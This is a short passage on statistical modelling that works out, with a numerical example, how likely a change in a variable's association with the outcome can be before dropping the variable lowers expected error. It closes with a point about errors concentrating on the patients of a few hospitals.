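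When a variable's association with the outcome may change, the possible gain and loss from including it give a rough threshold for how likely a change can be before the variable should be dropped. In the running example, including $N$ lowers the error by 0.5 if nothing changes and raises it by 3.5 if the association reverses, so it reduces the expected error only if the chance of a reversal is below one in eight. If the association could disappear but not reverse, the loss would be 0.75 and the threshold would be 40 per cent. These thresholds weight all errors equally. A developer whose software goes to hundreds of hospitals may want a lower threshold, because a reversal would concentrate the errors on the patients of a few hospitals, where the model would do worse than guessing the mean.
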